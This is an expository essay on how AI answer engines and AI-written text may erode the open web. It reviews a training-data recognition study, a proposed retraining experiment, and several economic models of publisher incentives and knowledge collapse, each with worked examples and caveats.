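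On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. If one older and one newer book are picked at random, the older one gets the higher recognition score 82 percent of the time. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and the smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56, both close to chance. The result suggests that GPT-4o was trained on some of the paywalled text, but the evidence is preliminary. The score comes from only 24 books, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96, and the researchers found that two of the books treated as unseen may have been available earlier. Tim O'Reilly, who co-wrote the study, works for the publisher and so has an interest in the outcome.

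### Knowledge that only new reporting supplies

Models kept improving through 2026 while AI text spread across the web, which is evidence against a general decline in models. But more computing power and better training methods could have outweighed a small loss from the changing web. Better scores in mathematics or programming also don't show whether models can correctly explain why a town council rejected a housing plan last month.

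Niche facts are the most easily lost, because few pages contain them. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised set of short factual questions, excludes questions whose reference pages came from publishers that restrict AI crawlers, because the answers to niche questions might appear on very few sites. This cut the set by 30.4 percent, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. Removing these questions respects the publishers' choices, but it also makes the test less able to detect a loss of the knowledge those publishers supply.

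A better experiment would begin with several thousand facts that first appeared after a model's training data ended, some from a single local newspaper or specialist site and others from many outlets. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) offers part of the design. It trains six open models further on later web crawls and tests them on questions from before and after their original cutoff dates.

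Researchers could start with identical copies of one model and give each the same amount of further training on a different corpus:

- the full recent crawl
- the crawl without the original reports, but with other sites' copies
- the crawl without the reports or any text derived from them, with older human text in their place
- the same reduced crawl, with AI-written pages in place of the reports

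Comparing the first two would measure the effect of blocking. Comparing the first and third would come closer to measuring what happens when nobody writes the report. The fourth would show whether AI-written replacements make matters worse. The model would need to be large enough to retain facts that appear only once or twice, and Fan and colleagues doubt that theirs was.

The test would also need many questions. With 1,000 questions and scores near 50 percent, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 4.4 percentage points if the scores are treated as independent, and with 10,000 questions it is about 1.4. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance.

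The researchers should then ask the same questions with web search turned on, because an answer engine can still find a fact missing from its training data if it can retrieve a page that contains it. To simulate a world where nobody wrote a particular report, they would have to remove the original and all its copies from the search index as well as from the training data.

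## Economic models of the long run

Traffic studies and training experiments cover a few years at most. To study what might happen over decades, economists and computer scientists use mathematical models. They make assumptions about how publishers, readers and AI companies respond to incentives, then derive the consequences. Several recent models lead to opposite conclusions about the web, mostly because they differ in which choices people can make.

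### The crawlable web as a shared resource

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, treats the pages open to crawlers as a shared resource that any engine can use and no engine has to maintain. Each publisher has a quality θ (theta) between 0 and 1. The engine has an extraction rate *e*, the share of a page's value that it keeps without sending back a visit. At *e* = 0 it works like a traditional search engine, and at *e* = 1 its answers replace every visit. A publisher stays open to the crawler if

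r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

The left side is the publisher's income from staying open. *r* is the income per unit of quality when search sends all its visits, and (1 − *e*) is the share of that income left after extraction. The right side is the income from closing. ω (omega) is the income per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and κ (kappa) is the cost of closing, which is the same for every publisher.

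Suppose quality θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with *r* = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.2. The best publisher would earn 0.4 by closing, so neither it nor any other publisher closes until *e* passes 0.6. At *e* = 0.8, a publisher earns 0.2θ by staying open and 0.6θ − 0.2 by closing. These are equal at θ = 0.5, so the better half of publishers close, and the average quality of those still open falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best close first because better work earns more from subscriptions and licences, while closing costs every publisher the same.

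Extraction harms the corpus in two other ways. Publishers that stay open earn less, so they pay for less new content. Peyronnet sets the renewal rate at π*r*(1 − *e*)μ, where π (pi) is the amount of content that each unit of income produces, and μ (mu) is the share of publishers still open times their average quality. Content also goes out of date faster, because publishers move from lasting reference pages, which an answer can easily replace, to live data and other short-lived material. With π = 1 and a decay rate λ (lambda) of 0.05 + 0.05*e*, the example gives these results:

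| Extraction rate | Publishers still open | Their average quality | Renewal rate | Decay rate | Final size of corpus, as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 90% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.070 | 77% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 60% |
| 0.65 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 26% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.090 | 0% |

Capacity is the largest corpus that readers' attention and the supply of topics can support. Renewal equals decay at about *e* = 0.68. The corpus eventually dies out above that value, while below it, the corpus shrinks but can recover if the engine extracts less. The steepest losses come just above *e* = 0.6, when the best publishers' income no longer pays for open pages and they begin to leave.

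### Short-sighted and competing engines

A short-sighted engine maximizes the value of today's answers, which is *e* times average quality, and ignores the future of the corpus. Extracting more has no downside for it until publishers start to leave, so it never stops before that point. In the example, it sets *e* at exactly 0.6, and the corpus survives at 60 percent of capacity. An engine that planned for the long run would set *e* at about 0.57 and keep the corpus at 63 percent, so short-sightedness does little harm in this example.

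That result depends heavily on π, the amount of new content each unit of income pays for. If π were a quarter as large, the threshold would fall to about 0.43, and the same short-sighted engine would destroy the corpus.

Competition makes restraint less rewarding. Suppose four short-sighted engines share searches equally, and each extracts at a rate of 0.6. If one raises its rate to 1, the average rises only to 0.7, and quality falls from 0.5 to 0.33. That engine keeps the full value of each page, so its payoff per search rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The others have the same incentive, and all four end up at a rate of 1, far above the threshold.

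Engines that plan ahead stay below the threshold but approach it as their number grows. In Peyronnet's numerical example, the threshold is about 0.74, and one engine extracts at 0.54, two at 0.62 and fifty at 0.72. The proof of this result requires each further increase in extraction to do at least as much damage as the last. Peyronnet's numbers meet that condition, but those in the example above don't.

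Users can also favour too much extraction. Peyronnet assumes that they always prefer a direct answer, and still finds that the extraction rate that is best for them in the long run is no higher than the rate a single far-sighted engine would choose. A company that set the rate by measuring satisfaction would miss this, because satisfaction always rises with extraction while the set of pages stays the same. Short randomized experiments on readers have the same limitation, since both groups search the same web.

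### Why the corpus dies out in the model

Peyronnet assumes that renewal is proportional to the amount of existing content, a standard assumption for resources such as fish. A small stock of fish produces few young, but a newspaper can write an article however small the rest of the web is. If renewal depended only on publishers' income and the room left for new pages, the example would have no threshold below *e* = 1, and at *e* = 0.8 the corpus would settle at about 22 percent of capacity. Peyronnet's assumption fits Stack Overflow better, because experts have less reason to visit when few people ask questions.

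The model also leaves out people who write for reasons other than income from search visits, so at *e* = 1 nobody produces anything new. If volunteers, campaigners and companies with products to sell added new content at slightly more than a fifth of the rate that search visits pay for when *e* = 0, the corpus in the example would shrink but never disappear.

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, which gives some support to the prediction that the best publishers leave first. But many of the reputable sites block only training crawlers, which send no visitors, so they lose little by blocking them. Google let websites leave AI Overviews in August 2026, and Liu found that hardly any had done so after eleven weeks.

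The model can accommodate that result because nobody leaves until extraction is high enough. In the example, the threshold is 0.6. This isn't directly comparable to the experimental finding that overviews remove about 40 percent of clicks on the searches where they appear, because Peyronnet's *e* combines lost visits, the value the engine keeps and the pressure that publishers feel. Nobody has measured that combination. A publisher that closes in the model also gives up all its search income, whereas a site that uses Google's setting keeps its ordinary listings.

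The assumption that content will age faster has the least support. Peyronnet gives no measurements of it and assumes that the decay rate rises linearly with *e*.

### Human and AI creators side by side

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*. Creators in their model compete for attention, and each one's share depends on the amount and quality of what they produce. AI competes too, but it learns from human work on the same topic, so its output falls when people create less. This dependence keeps AI from replacing everyone, and under fairly mild conditions the competition settles into a single stable outcome in which people keep creating.

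Yao and colleagues then let every creator use AI for free. For a single topic, they prove that a stable outcome exists in which the creators with the highest costs switch to AI and the most efficient keep working by hand. In simulations, better AI raised the average output and earnings of those who kept working by hand, but reduced total human output. Humans and AI can therefore coexist even if most human work disappears.

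Peyronnet expects the best publishers to leave the open web, because subscriptions and licences suit them best. Yao and colleagues expect the most efficient creators to stay, because the alternative in their model is free AI, which suits the least efficient. Both could happen at once, with strong publishers moving behind paywalls and chatbots replacing weaker writers on the open web. Existing measurements fit that combination. Reputable news sites block crawlers most often, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text more than twice as often on the least central sites as on the most central. Neither measurement shows why site owners made those choices.

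AI can also change which subjects people cover. Chaimanowong's *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) assumes that anyone can publish AI content at no cost but can't control its subject. In the model, AI floods some subjects and leaves niche ones short of material. The second assumption doesn't fit a company that asks a chatbot for a page on one narrow topic, as the owners of many AI-written sites seem to do.

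Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, argues that human creators and AI will coexist, using an analogy with investors. If share prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather more, and prices would go out of date. Likewise, if AI supplied all content, nobody would pay to create anything new, and AI would have only old material to learn from. Some people must therefore be able to profit from new work. The argument assumes that AI cannot learn about new events by itself and that creators earn something before AI copies their work, but an answer engine can fetch a news report within minutes of publication. Even if Li is right, the argument requires only a very small number of paid reporters.

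Joshua Gans's *Will user-contributed AI training data eat its own tail?* (2024) offers another optimistic model. In it, according to Peyronnet, AI takes over the easy tasks, and training on users' contributions can raise overall quality. Stack Overflow partly fits this pattern, since a much larger share of its questions are now advanced. But the number of advanced questions appears to have fallen by about six-sevenths. People would contribute more good work in total only if they spent the time they save on harder contributions and published them.

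### One buyer for training text

Payment for training text could replace some of the income that publishers lose when fewer people visit their sites. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that even strong copyright wouldn't give creators enough reason to do good work, because a dominant AI company would pay too little. In the paper's model, one company buys text from many creators. Each text is an imperfect guide to the best answer because it contains individual errors, which the creator can reduce with effort, and errors that come from following a common trend. Original creators follow the trend less than imitators do.

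In a simple model, the company's power leads an original creator to make only half the effort that would be best for society. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1, and *h* units cost the creator *h*²/2. The best level for society is *h* = 1, where slightly more effort would cost as much as it is worth. To get *h* units, the company must offer a price of *h* for each, or *h*² in total. Its profit, *h* − *h*², is highest at *h* = 0.5.

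Imitators' effort falls less far below the ideal than original creators' effort does. Imitators' texts overlap, so the first few are valuable and the rest add little. Society therefore needs only a modest amount of such work, and the company would lose a lot of accuracy by halving that amount. In a very large market of identical imitators, each makes about 79 percent of the ideal effort. Dai and colleagues call the larger shortfall for original work the "originality penalty". The term refers to effort and doesn't mean that original work earns a lower price.

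Dai and colleagues also describe a "curse of precision", in which improving an AI model eventually undermines it. Imitators rely more on a better model, so their texts become more alike and less useful for training. The company then pays less, and original creators may leave. This happens only if the company pays everyone the same price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would stay if the company could identify them and pay them more.

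Both assumptions fit large publishers poorly, because these publishers can sell to several AI companies and some have negotiated their own agreements. The model may better describe small sites, which have little bargaining power and whose originality is expensive to check. But no study has measured how licensing payments affect creators' effort, so there is no direct evidence of an originality penalty.

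### Competition for citations

Publishers may also change their pages to win citations. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues' *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers that each want credit in an answer but are penalized for moving away from what they originally wanted to write. The engine blends the pages it retrieves with information already in its model. When one publisher rewrites a page, the answer can change, which gives others a reason to rewrite theirs.

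Dekel and colleagues prove that publishers eventually stop rewriting their pages if the engine uses every page and credit rises linearly with relevance. Publishers may keep rewriting indefinitely if all the credit goes to the page closest to the answer, or if the engine retrieves only some of the pages, as web search does.

Stability isn't always better for readers. In the researchers' simulations with five publishers, competition almost never settled when the winner took all the credit. Yet that rule often produced more relevant answers and citations than the stable one, at a higher cost to publishers.

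*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) also finds that winner-takes-all rewards can be unstable. In its model, AI lets each creator's effort improve everyone else's content.

The growing industry that optimizes pages for answer engines shows that some publishers do compete for citations. Citations also change from day to day, but chance seems to explain most of that. Dekel and colleagues treat credit as the reward, but real citations seldom bring visits. Their model also assumes that every publisher keeps publishing, so it can't predict whether the web will shrink.

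### Less reason to learn

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a loss of knowledge that begins with readers. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of the general knowledge spreads to others. AI gives advice about the particular case, so people study less and contribute less to what everyone knows.

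General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures the stock of it by a number *X*, which is higher when people know more. In each period, learning adds to *X* and change in the world reduces it:

new X = 1 / [1 / (X + learning) + change]

With change set at 0.1, a stock of general knowledge of 5 stays at 5 if people keep adding 5 through learning. If AI cuts learning to 2 and learning falls no further, the stock drops to about 3.6 and stays there. A collapse requires a feedback loop in which having less general knowledge makes studying a particular case less useful, so people study even less.

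The stock of general knowledge can fall to zero only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. In the model, the cost of *x* units of effort is *x*^α/α, and collapse is possible when α is below 1.25. At that limit, a 10 percent fall in the reward per unit of effort would cut effort by 34 percent. If people respond less strongly, perhaps because their profession requires training, AI reduces the stock but does not bring it to zero.

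Kallel and El Louadi (2026) say in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has estimated how strongly people respond. They add that people may put the effort they save into harder problems and share what they learn. The decline of Stack Overflow is consistent with a loss of shared knowledge, but it would look the same if programmers were doing the same reasoning in private chats.

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that advice is useless to somebody without general knowledge. That is doubtful for many tasks, since a person who can't program can still use working code from a chatbot. In the main version of the model, AI adds no general knowledge. When the researchers allow it to add some, knowledge never disappears entirely.

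In the model, tools that collect and share general knowledge, including internet search, make people better off, so not every answer engine is harmful. An overview that explains how mortgages work is closer to such a tool, while a chatbot that chooses a mortgage for someone is closer to the kind of AI that discourages learning.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialized AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one area. This is a reason to care about how many answer engines people use, as well as how many websites those engines cite.

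### Remedies and forecasts

The models support different remedies, each with its own obstacle:

| Model | Remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Peyronnet | Engines send sources a minimum number of visits, or leave some details for the source's page | An engine gains by extracting more than its rivals |
| Chaimanowong | A platform pays some creators extra, without having to detect AI content | Most websites have no account with the engine that uses their pages |
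| Dai and colleagues | An intermediary sells creators' work collectively and rewards originality | The intermediary must know how original each creator is |
| Dekel and colleagues | Engines spread credit across all relevant publishers | An engine can't use every page on the web in an answer |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Regulators limit the accuracy of personal AI advice, and communities share knowledge better | Limiting accuracy makes today's advice worse |

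Peyronnet also supports payments for crawling, for new content and for each source's contribution to an answer. These payments can keep publishers in business and fund more writing, especially if publishers bargain collectively. But each engine's operator would still have a reason to extract too much. Yao and colleagues' results and Li's argument suggest that some human work would survive without any of these measures, though perhaps not enough to cover a town council or a rare disease.

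The most drastic proposal from the knowledge-collapse model is a temporary ban on AI that gives personal advice, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy (MIT Stone Center, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?*, 2026). The ban would give people time to rebuild general knowledge. Its benefits depend on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody has estimated, while people would immediately lose good medical or financial advice. Better public forums and open archives are safer because, in the model, they help however strongly people respond.

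None of these models can yet forecast the future of the web. Peyronnet chose numbers to illustrate the theory, and Yao et al. and Dekel et al. ran simulations with invented creators. Peyronnet cites the early estimate that AI Overviews cut daily traffic to the Wikipedia articles exposed to them by about 15 percent, but doesn't use it to set the extraction rate. Even with an accurate figure for lost clicks, researchers couldn't locate Peyronnet's threshold without measuring the quantities that matter most: how much new writing each dollar of search income pays for, how much people would write without that income, and how quickly pages lose their value.
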